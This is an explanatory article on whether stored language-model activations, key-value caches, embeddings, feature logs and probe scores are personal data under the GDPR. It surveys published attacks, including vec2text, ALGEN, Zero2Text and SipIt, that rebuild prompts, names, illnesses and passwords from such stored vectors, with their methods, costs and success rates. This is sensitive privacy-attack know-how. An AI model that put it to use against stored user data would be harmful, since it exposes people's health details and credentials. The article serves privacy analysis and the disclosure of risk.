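# Are stored model activations, embeddings and feature logs personal data?

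## What are stored activations, embeddings and feature logs?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what text comes next. Software turns the text into numbers, the network transforms them in a series of steps, and software turns the result back into text. Most of the numbers in between disappear once the reply is finished, but companies keep some of them to search documents by meaning, avoid repeating computations, study how models work, or catch misuse. The resulting files hold activations, key-value caches, embeddings, feature logs or scores, and look like very long lists of decimals when opened.

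Data-protection law covers information about people. The main such law in the European Union is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A company that holds what the GDPR calls personal data needs a lawful reason for keeping it and has to answer people who ask for a copy or for deletion. These duties apply to stored activations, embeddings and feature logs only if they count as personal data.

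Suppose a person with an account at a chat service types the 53-character question, "Can I drink wine while I am taking lithium every day?" Psychiatrists prescribe lithium mostly for bipolar disorder, so the question contains information about the writer's health.

### One message through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that passes text through a stack of similar layers. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) uses Llama-3 8B, an open model from Meta, as a typical case. It has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so it represents each piece of text as a list (a vector) of 4,096 numbers.

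First, a tokenizer cuts the message into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed dictionary. Llama-3's dictionary has more than 120,000 entries. We assume that the lithium question becomes 12 tokens, one for each of its 11 words and one for the question mark, and ignore the marker tokens that chat software adds. Each token has an ID number, which identifies one row of 4,096 numbers, called a vector, in a table that the model learned in training. At this point, "lithium" has the same vector as in any other sentence.

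Each layer then updates every token's vector in two steps. The first, called attention, adds information from earlier tokens, and the second transforms the result. The layer outputs a new vector of 4,096 numbers for each token, called the token's activation, or hidden state, at that layer. By the middle layers, the activation at "lithium" also reflects "I am taking".

Because of this mixing, the vectors for the three tokens after "lithium" all depend partly on that word, so an operator who deleted only the activations at "lithium" might well leave traces of the medicine in the later vectors.

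After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for every entry in the dictionary. Software uses those scores to pick the next token, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. The model also computes activations for every token of the reply, so the stored activations for a conversation usually take up far more space than those for the user's messages alone.

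At 2 bytes per number, one activation takes 8,192 bytes. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) gives the same figure for Llama-3.1 8B. The stored numbers don't look like language, but Dong and colleagues rebuilt long prompts from them.

### The key-value cache

For attention, each layer of the model computes three more vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and an earlier token's key determines how much of the earlier token's value is added to the later token's vector. The keys and values of old tokens stay the same as a conversation grows, so software saves them in a key-value cache to avoid processing the old text again.

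The key-value cache's size per token is 2 (one key and one value) × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number. A head is one of several attention calculations that run in parallel in a layer. For Llama-3.1-8B, *KV-LTM* (2026) gives 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2, or 131,072 bytes. Groups of query heads in that model share 8 key-value heads, which makes the cache smaller. Vicuna-7B, an older model with the same depth and width, has 32 key-value heads and no sharing, and *Tail-Optimized Caching for LLM Inference* (2025) gives 524,288 bytes per token for it. That is twice the combined size of all the token's activations.

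Commercial services sell this as prompt caching. OpenAI describes its cache as holding key-value tensors (arrays of numbers), "not the tokens themselves". How much this format protects privacy depends on what someone could work out from the tensors. Entries last at least 30 minutes by default on OpenAI's current models, and customers can pay for a 12-hour minimum. On some older models, entries can last up to 24 hours. Only the beginning of a prompt can be cached, and on current models it must be at least 1,024 tokens long. OpenAI would therefore cache the lithium question only as part of a longer prompt, such as a chat with lengthy instructions and earlier messages before the question.

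Other providers keep caches for similar periods. According to *Prompt caching*, Anthropic holds its caches in memory for 5 minutes or an hour, then promptly deletes them. Microsoft's Azure cloud offers an extended version that keeps the tensors for up to 24 hours, moving them to storage attached to the graphics processors when memory is full.

These caches are short-lived because their purpose is speed, but the technique doesn't require them to be. *KV-LTM* proposes keeping a personal assistant's caches from every session as its long-term memory. By the paper's calculation, a year of sessions on Llama-3.1-8B would fill more than a terabyte. The stored caches would contain the same kind of numbers as a five-minute cache, but they would form a lasting record of someone's conversations.

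### Embeddings

An embedding is a single fixed-length vector that represents a whole passage. A common way to make one is to run the passage through a model built for the purpose and average the vectors of all its tokens, which is called mean pooling. OpenAI's *Vector embeddings* gives a default length of 1,536 numbers for text-embedding-3-small, and the length is the same for a 12-token question as for a document of several thousand tokens.

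Training arranges these vectors so that passages with related meanings are close together. A search system embeds the user's query, measures the angle between that vector and each stored one (cosine similarity), and returns the closest matches. Search depends on this arrangement, so the lithium question would be near other questions about psychiatric medicines.

An embedding can also represent a person, although most embeddings in a database represent texts. One example in OpenAI's guide uses Amazon food reviews, each with the reviewer's user ID. The code averages the embeddings of each user's reviews into what the guide calls a user embedding. Even before a user receives a product, comparing their embedding with the product's predicts better than chance whether they will like it.

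### Feature logs

Single numbers inside an activation are hard to interpret. The standard explanation is that models mix many concepts into the same numbers, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to separate them. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, give the usual form, which in slightly simplified notation is:

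f = σ(E x + b)

x̂ = D f + c

Here x is the activation. The encoder multiplies it by a learned matrix E, adds a learned offset b, and applies a function σ that typically turns negative results into zero. The output f has one entry for each feature in the SAE's dictionary. The decoder uses its own matrix D and offset c to build x̂, an approximate copy of x. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁. The first term penalises a poor copy, and the second penalises large totals in f, which pushes most entries to zero. The constant λ balances the two terms.

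Some designs enforce the zeros by rule. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) keep the k largest entries for each activation and set the rest to zero. Koriagin and colleagues trained SAEs with dictionaries of roughly 16,000 to 128,000 features, with about 32 active per token in their main experiments and about 100 in a variant. The lithium example uses 50 per token, which is well within the normal range.

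A feature log is a record of which features were active, how strongly, and at which token. Much of its appeal is that operators only need to store the non-zero entries. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025), which applied SAEs to a forecasting network, reports that this saves considerable storage. Dugan and colleagues went further and kept only each feature's highest value across a document, which drops the token positions.

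The copy loses some information. In the main experiments of Koriagin and colleagues, the best SAE accounted for about 72% of the variation in activations not used in its training. A feature log is therefore a less complete record than the activations behind it, but it is much easier to read because researchers attach descriptions to the features. Dugan and colleagues collected snippets of text on which a feature fired at different strengths and had a language model write a description of at most 20 words. They then tested whether a model given only the description could predict how strongly the feature would fire on other documents. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a public collection of SAEs for the company's Gemma 3 models, includes a feature for online scams and fraudulent emails that responds to phrases such as "Nigerian Prince".

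For the lithium question, a line of the log might contain token 9, feature 48,213 and strength 6.2 (invented values). If feature 48,213 were described as "psychiatric medication", anyone with the list of descriptions could interpret the line.

### Probe scores

A probe skips the dictionary and answers one question. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest version takes the activations x₁ to x₁₂ from one layer near the middle of the model and computes:

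score = σ(w · (x₁ + … + x₁₂)/12 + b)

The vector w holds 4,096 weights, learned from examples that people or software have labelled as harmful or harmless. The function σ maps the result to a score between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds a chosen threshold, the service can intervene before continuing the reply. Running a probe takes little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations to answer.

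An operator can calculate the score, save it and discard the activations. The score's meaning depends on how the probe was trained. A probe trained to detect cyberattacks would presumably give the lithium question a low score, whereas one trained to detect mentions of mental illness should give it a high one.

### The example in its stored forms

The table gives sizes for a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, assuming 2 bytes for each number and, in the feature log, another 4 bytes for each feature's index.

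| Stored form | What it holds for the 12-token message | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 53 characters | 53 bytes |
| Activations, every layer | 384 vectors of 4,096 numbers | 3.1 MB |
| Activations, one layer | 12 vectors of 4,096 numbers | 98 KB |
| Key-value cache | Keys and values for 12 tokens in 32 layers | 1.6 MB with shared heads, 6.3 MB without |
| Embedding | One vector of 1,536 numbers | 3 KB |
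| Feature log | About 600 index-value pairs | 3.6 KB |
| Probe score | One number | 2 bytes |

Every record except the probe score takes up more storage than the sentence itself, so keeping these records instead of the text would not save space. The full set of activations is about 59,000 times larger than the sentence.

### Who keeps them, and what sits beside the numbers

Researchers who study the internals of models store raw activations so that they can train many SAEs without generating the activations again. Koriagin and colleagues put the storage for 1.28 billion activations from a single layer at 9.54 tebibytes, and much of their paper is about reducing that requirement. Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data to produce *Gemma Scope 2* but did not say how much of it was activations. Koriagin and colleagues ran their main experiments on FineWeb, a collection of public web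 pages, which has no account holders but does contain many people's names.

Embeddings are mostly stored in vector databases, which companies use to search support tickets, documents or past chats. Pinecone's *Data modeling* describes a record in the company's database as an ID, a vector and optional metadata. For user data, Pinecone suggests IDs that begin with the user's own ID, and its sample metadata includes a creation date and the original passage. When the passage is in the same record as the vector, it makes little practical difference whether the vector alone is personal data.

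Caches can carry labels too. OpenAI lets developers assign a separate cache key to each of their customers, and its documentation gives "support:customer_123" as an example. Separate keys help protect privacy because they make it harder for one customer to learn what another has sent by submitting guesses and watching for cache hits.

Safety teams have the strongest reason to keep identifiers, because a warning about misuse is of little use unless they can tell which account or conversation it came from. According to *How long do you store my data?*, which covers consumer accounts, Anthropic may keep the text of a chat that its systems flag as a violation for up to 2 years and the safety classification scores for up to 7 years, so a score can outlast the conversation by five years. Anthropic does not specify whether probes or other classifiers produce the scores.

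The holder may also be a company the user has never heard of. Dong and colleagues mention outside auditors who inspect activations for safety problems, and arrangements that split a model's layers between servers run by different parties, which pass activations from one to the next.

### The legal vocabulary

Under the GDPR, personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. That person, here the one who asked about lithium, is the data subject. A controller decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor handles it on the controller's behalf. The processor can vary even when the model is the same. Anthropic's *API and data retention* names Anthropic as the processor for customers who use its own programming interface, and the cloud provider for those who reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock.

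Each stored form of the message is personal data if it relates to a person and someone can identify that person by means they are reasonably likely to use. The first condition is more likely to be met by activations from a question about one's own medicine than by activations from a recipe, even if both came from the same account. Identifying the person is easy if an account number is stored in the next column, but much harder from a single unlabelled vector among a billion others.

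## Can text be rebuilt from a stored embedding?

An embedding stored without an account number can still identify a person if someone can turn it back into text that contains a name. This is often possible for short passages. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues recovered 92% of 32-token passages word for word under favourable conditions. Longer passages are much harder to recover exactly, but an imperfect reconstruction can still contain the right name or illness.

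An embedding is more than large enough to hold a short text, but the encoder (the model that produces embeddings) is not trained to preserve exact words. Researchers therefore had to test how much of the wording survives.

### From loose words to sentences

Early attacks recovered words without their order. Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, recovered more than half of the input words from nearly all the encoders they tested. How much this reveals depends on which words are recovered. For the lithium question, "wine" and "lithium" would reveal the topic, unlike "can", "I" and "am", which would reveal nothing.

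*Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect* (Li, Xu and Song, 2023) gives an example in which the older attacks returned mostly punctuation and uninformative words. The paper's method, the Generative Embedding Inversion Attack (GEIA), trains a language model to write the sentence with the embedding as its first input. The model predicts each word from the embedding and the words it has already written, so its output reads like normal text. The example used embeddings of one sentence from five encoders. GEIA recovered "love plants" every time, and "hiking" and "environmental activist" three times out of five.

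*Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks* (Tragoudaras, Aslanidis and colleagues, 2025) repeated the GEIA experiments and came within 1–2% of the original scores. But GEIA recovers a text's meaning better than its exact wording. When Morris and colleagues tested a decoder of this type on 32-token passages, it reproduced none of them exactly.

### How vec2text works

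The method that Morris and colleagues developed, vec2text, adds feedback. It searches for the text x that maximises

cos(φ(x), e)

where φ is the encoder, e is the stored embedding, and cos is the cosine similarity that search systems use. Trying every possible text would take far too long, so the attack starts with a guess and improves it:

1. A language model called the inverter writes a first guess from e alone. The attacker trains it beforehand on a large set of passages and their embeddings.
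2. The attacker runs the guess through the encoder to get its embedding, ê.
3. A second model, the corrector, takes e, ê, the difference e − ê and the words of the guess, and writes a revised text.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds, or until the similarity stops rising.

In one example, the target was a sentence about the German artist Nabo Gass, born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. The first guess had the right name but the wrong town and a birth date of 11 August 1974, and its embedding had a similarity of 0.85 to the target's. The second guess corrected the year and added that Gass is a painter and glass artist. The third lacked only a comma, and the fourth was exact, with a similarity of 1.00. Different texts very rarely share an embedding, so an attacker who sees a similarity of 1 can tell that the guess is correct.

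Most of the success comes from embedding the guesses and giving the results to the corrector. After 50 rounds, a corrector with this feedback recovered 52.0% of passages exactly, compared with 4.2% for one without it.

The 92% figure is for Wikipedia passages embedded with GTR-base, an open encoder whose embeddings have 768 numbers. Reaching that rate took 50 rounds and a search that kept several candidate texts in each round. With only one candidate, the rate was 40.6%. For text-embedding-ada-002, an older OpenAI encoder, the search with several candidates recovered 60.9% of web passages of about 32 tokens.

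In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Langerak and colleagues (2025) reran these tests with Morris and colleagues' released models. For GTR-base they got 94%, slightly more than the original. For ada-002 they got only 4.8% on 32-token passages, but they had to use a model trained on passages of up to 128 tokens because the one trained for 32 tokens was not public. On passages of about 81 tokens, that model recovered 8.1%, almost the same as the original 8.0%. The main result therefore holds up, but an attacker may need a model trained for roughly the right length.

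### Current commercial embeddings

*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) trained vec2text for two commercial encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and again for GTR-base. The study tested the attack on 800 English texts in each of five categories. Every text was 60 to 80 characters long, slightly longer than the lithium question. The attack made at most five corrections, with one candidate at a time. The table gives the percentage of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capital letters and surrounding spaces.

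| Category | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4 | 31.6 | 14.8 |
| General instructions | 24.5 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 19.8 | 12.6 | 8.1 |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| Short code snippets | 9.8 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

The instructions are prompts like those people give chatbots. Those about health may be easier to recover because many follow a pattern, such as "What are the symptoms of...", which a language model can reproduce from its training. Elaasar and Lopes did not run the attack with a missing or wrong embedding, so the size of this effect is unknown. It is unlikely to explain most of the 47.4%, since the pattern doesn't indicate which illness the person asked about.

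Code was the hardest category to reconstruct. The attack on text-embedding-3-small turned the embedding of a one-line Python function that adds two numbers into a line ending in "return return". Code's unusual punctuation and the corrector's lack of training on code may explain this, but the experiments don't separate the two.

Elaasar and Lopes acknowledge other limits to the study. They trained each attack only once, so another run might change the rates. They selected the health prompts by keyword from a public collection rather than using patient records. They also didn't count how often names, numbers or illnesses survived in the inexact reconstructions.

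However, a determined attacker could probably achieve much higher percentages. These came from a light search, with five corrections and one candidate, and Morris and colleagues more than doubled their exact matches on GTR-base by keeping more candidates.

Training takes most of the computing time. For text-embedding-3-small, the inverter took about 13 hours and the corrector about 48 hours on five graphics processors. The times for mistral-embed were similar, and GTR-base took about 32 hours in total. An attacker has to train only once for each encoder. After that, rebuilding 800 texts from their text-embedding-3-small embeddings took about 55 minutes on one processor, or roughly four seconds per text.

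### Attacks that need less

Vec2text requires a large set of texts with matching embeddings. An attacker can buy the embeddings if the encoder is a public service. Morris and colleagues calculated that embedding 5 million documents of 70 tokens each would cost $35 at OpenAI's 2023 price. Later attacks need fewer text-embedding pairs, less training or less access to the encoder.

In *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack*, Huang, Tsai and colleagues (2024) studied the case where an attacker has some leaked pairs of texts and embeddings but can't use the encoder that produced them. Their method, TEIA, trains a substitute encoder on those pairs and uses it to train the attack.

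Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, needed at most 1,000 pairs. Their attacker first trains a model to turn embeddings from an encoder of their own into text. This takes 150,000 public texts and about three hours on one graphics processor. The attacker then has to convert the stolen embeddings into the format of their own encoder, for which ALGEN uses a single matrix W that minimises

Σ ‖aᵢ − vᵢW‖²

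Here vᵢ is the stolen embedding of leaked text i, and aᵢ is the attacker's own embedding of the same text. A standard least-squares formula gives W without training. The attacker can then multiply any other embedding from the same source by W and feed the result to their model.

With 1,000 pairs, the reconstructions scored 38 to 46 across six encoders on ROUGE-L, which measures from 0 to 100 how much two texts share the same words in the same order. With one pair, they scored about 10, compared with 7 for random vectors, so an attacker learns very little from one pair. Chen and colleagues nevertheless describe the one-pair attack as partially successful.

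ZSinvert needs neither text-embedding pairs nor training. A general-purpose language model writes a rough candidate text, then repeatedly paraphrases and corrects it to bring its embedding closer to the target (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, *Embedding Inference Attack*, 2026). The procedure works on any encoder the attacker can query, and it aims to recover a text's meaning more than its exact words.

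The Zero2Text attack (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds the text one token at a time. A small language model proposes many continuations, and the attacker's own encoder embeds them. The attack sends some of these to the target encoder and uses the embeddings it returns to fit a matrix similar to ALGEN's, but for this one text. It then uses the matrix to score the other candidates without further queries. Each text takes about 2,180 queries containing about 14,000 tokens in total, which would have cost around a seventh of a cent at the 2023 price.

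On web passages embedded with text-embedding-3-small, Zero2Text scored 25.6 on ROUGE-L, compared with 13.7 for ALGEN and 8.3 for vec2text. Kim and colleagues gave ALGEN and vec2text only 1,000 pairs of texts and embeddings, taken from a different collection of texts. Vec2text normally trains on millions of pairs, so the comparison shows which attack works best for someone with few resources, but not which is strongest overall.

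*Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) instead eliminates the repeated queries. Its model reconstructs the text from the embedding alone, without having to embed its guesses.

The next table compares what an attacker needs besides the stored embedding. The pair counts for GEIA and TEIA come from Chen and colleagues.

| Attack | Texts with matching embeddings | Training | Encoder queries for each stolen embedding |
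|---|---|---|---|
| vec2text | Millions | Inverter and corrector for each encoder | One for each guess, about 3,100 in the Zero2Text comparison |
| GEIA | About 100,000 | Decoder for each encoder | None |
| TEIA | About 8,000 | Substitute encoder and decoder | None |
| ALGEN | 1 to 1,000 | One text generator, reusable across encoders | None |
| ZSinvert | None | None | Repeated queries |
| Zero2Text | None | None | About 2,180 |

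Raelijohn and colleagues list ALGEN as needing only leaked embeddings, but the formula for W also requires the corresponding texts. A company that runs its own encoder can create as many text-embedding pairs and run as many queries as it likes, so it could use any of these attacks on its own database.

### Long texts, unfamiliar subjects and unknown encoders

Text length is the clearest limit on recovery. For ada-002, the share of texts recovered exactly fell from 60.9% at about 32 tokens to 8.0% at about 81. Most of the words were still recovered at the longer length, where the reconstructions scored 84 out of 100 on a measure of word overlap that ignores order. Morris and colleagues reported scores of 52 to 65 on passages of about 128 tokens from news and scientific collections, which also differed in subject from the training data. Seputis and colleagues got only 36 to 44 on four of the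 same collections, and suspect that the original tests used other versions of the model and smaller samples.

Morris and colleagues tested only texts of up to 128 tokens, although many systems embed documents of several thousand. A stored search query or short chat message is therefore much more likely to be recovered exactly than a long report.

An unfamiliar subject makes some attacks much weaker. When Chen and colleagues tested ALGEN on a different collection from the one used in training, its scores fell to between 15 and 22. Zero2Text, which adjusts to each text separately, scored 25.6 against text-embedding-3-small on both general web passages and medical abstracts. Attacks may also recover meaning across languages. ALGEN turned the embedding of a French phrase about an organic compound containing only carbon into the English phrase "a chemical compound composed of carbon".

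Most of these attacks also depend on knowing which encoder produced the embeddings. The length of the vector narrows the choice, and Raelijohn and colleagues showed that an attacker may be able to identify the encoder from search results alone. If the documents in a search system are public, the attacker can build a copy of the system with each candidate encoder, send the same query to the original and the copies, and rule out the candidates that return different documents. In a test with 13 open encoders and three results per search, 1,249 of 7,433 generated questions distinguished all the encoders, as did all 11 strings of random letters. The method fails if the real encoder is not among the candidates.

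*Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026) reports a case in which inversion failed. Its encoder produces one vector for every four tokens and adds noise. An attack in the style of ZSinvert recovered no meaningful wording, even after the experimenters averaged the vectors into one. Both tests included the noise, so the noise may have protected the text more than the averaging did.

### Recovering a name or an illness

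Exact recovery is a strict measure because one wrong comma counts as a failure. Whether information is about an identifiable person depends more on whether the name, the illness or another revealing detail is recovered.

Morris and colleagues tested this on hospital notes from MIMIC-III, a research database whose publishers had removed the patients' names. They used a version with invented names added back, kept only notes that contained a name, and cut each to 32 tokens. Vec2text recovered 26% of the notes exactly but 89% of the full names, even though it had been trained on Wikipedia. Embeddings could therefore expose many patients whose notes can't be recovered exactly.

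The medical details were less reliable. General words such as "arrived" and "transferred" were recovered best, and specific terms such as "hypoxic" were recovered worst. Some names were also slightly wrong, as when "Rhona Arntson" became "Rhona Arpson". Someone with a list of patients could still match a name this close to the right person. Morris and colleagues caution that a poor reconstruction doesn't rule out inferring broader facts, such as the area of medicine or the treatment.

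Elaasar and Lopes give a similar example with a question about the early signs of type 2 diabetes in adults. None of the attacks on the three encoders reproduced the question exactly, but all three reconstructions contained "type 2 diabetes". This is one selected example, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

Attackers with fewer resources recover far fewer details. With 1,000 pairs, ALGEN scored 20 to 24 out of 100 on recovering names of people, organisations, places and similar items. Missing and invented items both lower this score. ALGEN scored 28 to 34 on organisations but only 11 to 15 on dates. A reader who didn't know the original text would have trouble telling the correct details from the false ones.

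Only exact recovery matters for passwords. Seputis and colleagues embedded 1,000 leaked passwords at each of three levels of difficulty. The attack on ada-002 recovered 36% of the easy ones, such as "josue12", 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones. The attack on GTR-base recovered none. Embeddings can therefore preserve strings with little or no meaning, although recovery varies with the encoder and the attack model.

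Removing names before embedding a text protects against most of these attacks, but Tragoudaras and colleagues found a possible exception. They replaced names in Wikipedia sentences with placeholders, embedded the result, and checked whether their attack model rated the original sentence as more likely than one with substitute names. They concluded that the embeddings could reveal some of the missing details. The encoders had been trained on the original sentences, so the finding matters less for a private message that was not in an encoder's training data.

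An attacker who suspects what a text contains may not have to reconstruct it. For the lithium question, they could write "Can I drink wine while I am taking ... every day?", fill the gap with each of several hundred medicines, and embed every version. The version with lithium would have a similarity of 1 to the stored embedding if the wording matched the original exactly, and it might still be the closest match if the wording differed slightly.

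## Can a prompt be rebuilt from stored activations?

A prompt can be rebuilt from stored activations if the record includes the activation at every token and whoever holds the record also has the model. In published tests on three models, an algorithm called SipIt recovered every prompt word for word. Unlike an embedding, stored activations usually include a vector for each token, so an attacker can work out the text one token at a time. Recovery is less exact without the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), and much harder from a single activation.

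### Why different prompts give different activations

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts produce different activations in decoder-only transformers. Nearly all chat models use this design, in which a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it. The result is not obvious, because attention blends the vectors of many tokens, and normalisation, which rescales each vector, can turn different vectors into the same one.

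Let r(s; θ) be the final layer's activation at the last token of prompt s, in a model with weights θ. If training starts from random weights, then with probability one:

s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

This holds for every pair of prompts up to the model's maximum length. Mathematicians call such a mapping injective, and two prompts with the same activation would be a collision. The proof has three steps.

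The first step shows that collisions are rare among all possible weights. Every part of the network is a real-analytic function of the weights, which means that a power series describes it near every point. For two given prompts, the squared distance between their activations,

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²,

is therefore real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a line on a sheet of paper has no area. To rule out "zero everywhere", Nikolaou and colleagues construct one set of weights that separates the two prompts. If the last tokens differ, they choose weights that make the final activation depend only on the last token and its position. If the difference comes earlier, they set an attention head to carry information from the first differing token to the end.

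The second step concerns the random weights at the start of training. They are drawn from a continuous distribution, such as a bell curve, so the chance that they fall in a set with no volume is zero. The number of possible prompts is finite, so the chance that any two of them collide is also zero.

The third step deals with training, which repeatedly replaces the weights θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L measures the model's errors and η is the step size. This update can't flatten a region of possible weights that has volume into a set with zero volume, so the chance of a collision stays at zero after any finite number of updates. Someone could still create collisions on purpose, for example by giving two tokens the same input vector.

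The proof treats weights and activations as exact real numbers, but computers round them. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the theorem to each layer separately and notes that the proof does not cover common training practices such as clipping and low-precision updates.

Rounding also limits how many prompts a single vector can distinguish. At 2 bytes per number, a vector of 4,096 numbers has 65,536 bits. With a dictionary of 128,255 tokens, the possible prompts outnumber the possible vectors once prompts are longer than about 3,860 tokens, so some prompts must share a final activation. But nearly all of those prompts would be meaningless strings of tokens, and collisions between texts that people write could still be extremely rare.

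Tests on real models support this. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions (activations less than 0.000001 apart) in any model or layer. The smallest distance in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.129 in the middle layer. They then took the 10 prompts with the closest activations and extended each with every token in the vocabulary. For Gemma 3 1B, this gave more than 343 billion pairs, again without a collision.

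Von Strauss also found none among 100,000 other texts in Llama-3 and Qwen models, except after rounding the activations to 4 bits. These tests cover a tiny fraction of the possibilities, since there are about 2 × 10⁶¹ prompts of 12 tokens alone, and the evidence for the rest is the theorem.

### How SipIt recovers the text

SipIt takes the activations from one layer, in order, and finds the tokens that produced them. For the lithium question, it works as follows:

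1. The first activation depends only on the first token. SipIt runs candidate tokens through the model up to the chosen layer and compares each result with the stored activation. Only "Can" matches.
2. SipIt keeps "Can" and tries candidates for the second position. Only "I" reproduces the second activation.
3. The process continues in the same way. By the ninth position, SipIt has "Can I drink wine while I am taking", and only "lithium" reproduces the ninth activation.
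4. The search ends when the question mark matches the twelfth activation.

Two vectors match if they differ by less than a small tolerance, so slight errors in the stored numbers don't prevent recovery. In the worst case, SipIt tries the whole dictionary at every position. With Llama-3.1-8B's 128,255 tokens, a 12-token prompt would then take 12 × 128,255, or about 1.54 million, checks.

SipIt usually needs far fewer checks because it calculates how the unknown token's input vector would have to change to reduce the mismatch, then tests real tokens near the result. In a test on a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, it recovered all 50 prompts of 10 tokens, taking an average of about nine minutes each. It tried an average of 0.21% of the dictionary for each token. At that rate, the lithium question would take about 3,200 checks.

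Smaller models are faster to attack. On GPT-2 Small, SipIt recovered all 100 prompts of 20 tokens in an average of 28 seconds each. Ten of the prompts were random sequences of tokens, so the method doesn't rely on predictable text. Trying candidates in random order also worked, but took more than an hour per prompt. Using a deeper layer gave little protection, as recovery took only slightly longer from the last layer than from the first. Nikolaou and colleagues, who presented the work at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, argue that stored activations should have the same legal protection as the prompts.

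SipIt needs the activation at every position, but deleting a few may not stop a similar attack. If an operator removed the activation at "lithium", an attacker could recover the first eight tokens as before, then look for the pair of ninth and tenth tokens that reproduces the tenth activation. There are about 16.4 billion possible pairs, but using a language model to pick the 1,000 most likely tokens for each position would leave only a million to check. Each additional missing activation in a row would multiply the number of checks.

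The attacker also needs the weights of every layer up to the stored activation, as *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) points out. The model's operator has these weights, and so does anyone who downloads an open model, but an outsider who steals only the activations from a closed model does not.

Finally, SipIt assumes that the activations come from an ordinary run of the model. Researchers sometimes steer a model by adding a vector to its activations to change its behaviour. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026), SipIt recovered prompts exactly from ordinary activations but not from steered ones. With steered activations, choosing the closest token at each position gave only an approximate prompt. An operator who knew the added vector could presumably add it to the candidates' activations too, which should make exact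 matches possible again.

### Which words are easiest to recover

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, July 2026) describes a slower attack on GPT-2 Small. SipIt tests a real token at every step of its search, whereas this attack adjusts a free vector until the model's activation is close to the stored one, and only then tests the nearest real tokens.

With up to 1,000 adjustments and 2,000 candidates per token, the attack exactly recovered 66.9% of 450 web prompts, each 10 tokens long. Doubling the adjustments alone raised the rate to about 84%. With 2,000 adjustments and 10,000 candidates, the attack recovered 97.5% of 200 prompts. Słowikowski and Majewski also ran SipIt on 100 of these prompts. It recovered all of them at 0.65 seconds per token, compared with about 31 seconds for the more accurate version of their own attack.

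The study's most useful finding for privacy is that the attack recovered names, technical terms and digits more reliably than common words and punctuation. It failed most often on tokens such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. Common words have similar input vectors, so a small error can lead to the wrong one, while names, technical terms and digits have more distinctive vectors. In the lithium question, the attack would be more likely to miss "am" than "lithium".

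As with vec2text, an attacker can check a recovered prompt without seeing the original, by recomputing its activations and comparing them with the stored ones. The mismatch was around 10⁻¹¹ for exact recoveries, and roughly ten billion times larger by the end of a recovered prompt that contained an error.

### A safety auditor who keeps the activations

Dong and colleagues consider an "honest but curious" outside safety auditor, who carries out the audit as agreed but also keeps a copy of the activations and later tries to reconstruct users' prompts. A company that runs some layers of a split model could do the same. The attacker knows which layer the activations come from and may or may not have the model's weights.

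Dong and colleagues' attacks use the model's weights to search for all the tokens at once. They start with arbitrary input vectors, adjust them until the model produces the stored activations, and replace each vector with the nearest real token. For early layers, Embedding Recovery adjusts the vectors directly. In deeper layers, the calculated adjustments become so large that this search fails. Token Basis Selection avoids the problem by building each input vector from 4,096 fixed directions and adjusting only how much of each to use.

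The table shows results for 479 prompts of up to 63 tokens on Llama-2 7B, which has 32 layers. Token F1 ranges from 0 to 100 and falls when tokens are missing or wrong.

| Layer | Attack | Prompts recovered exactly (%) | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Embedding Recovery | 52.6 | 88.2 |
| 8 | Embedding Recovery | 6.1 | 87.9 |
| 8 | Token Basis Selection | 48.2 | 82.6 |
| 16 | Token Basis Selection | 31.7 | 69.1 |
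| 24 | Token Basis Selection | 27.4 | 75.3 |
| 32 | Token Basis Selection | 4.0 | 56.0 |

The low figures for the last layer are probably due more to the attack's limits than to lost information, since SipIt recovered prompts exactly from the last layer of GPT-2 Small.

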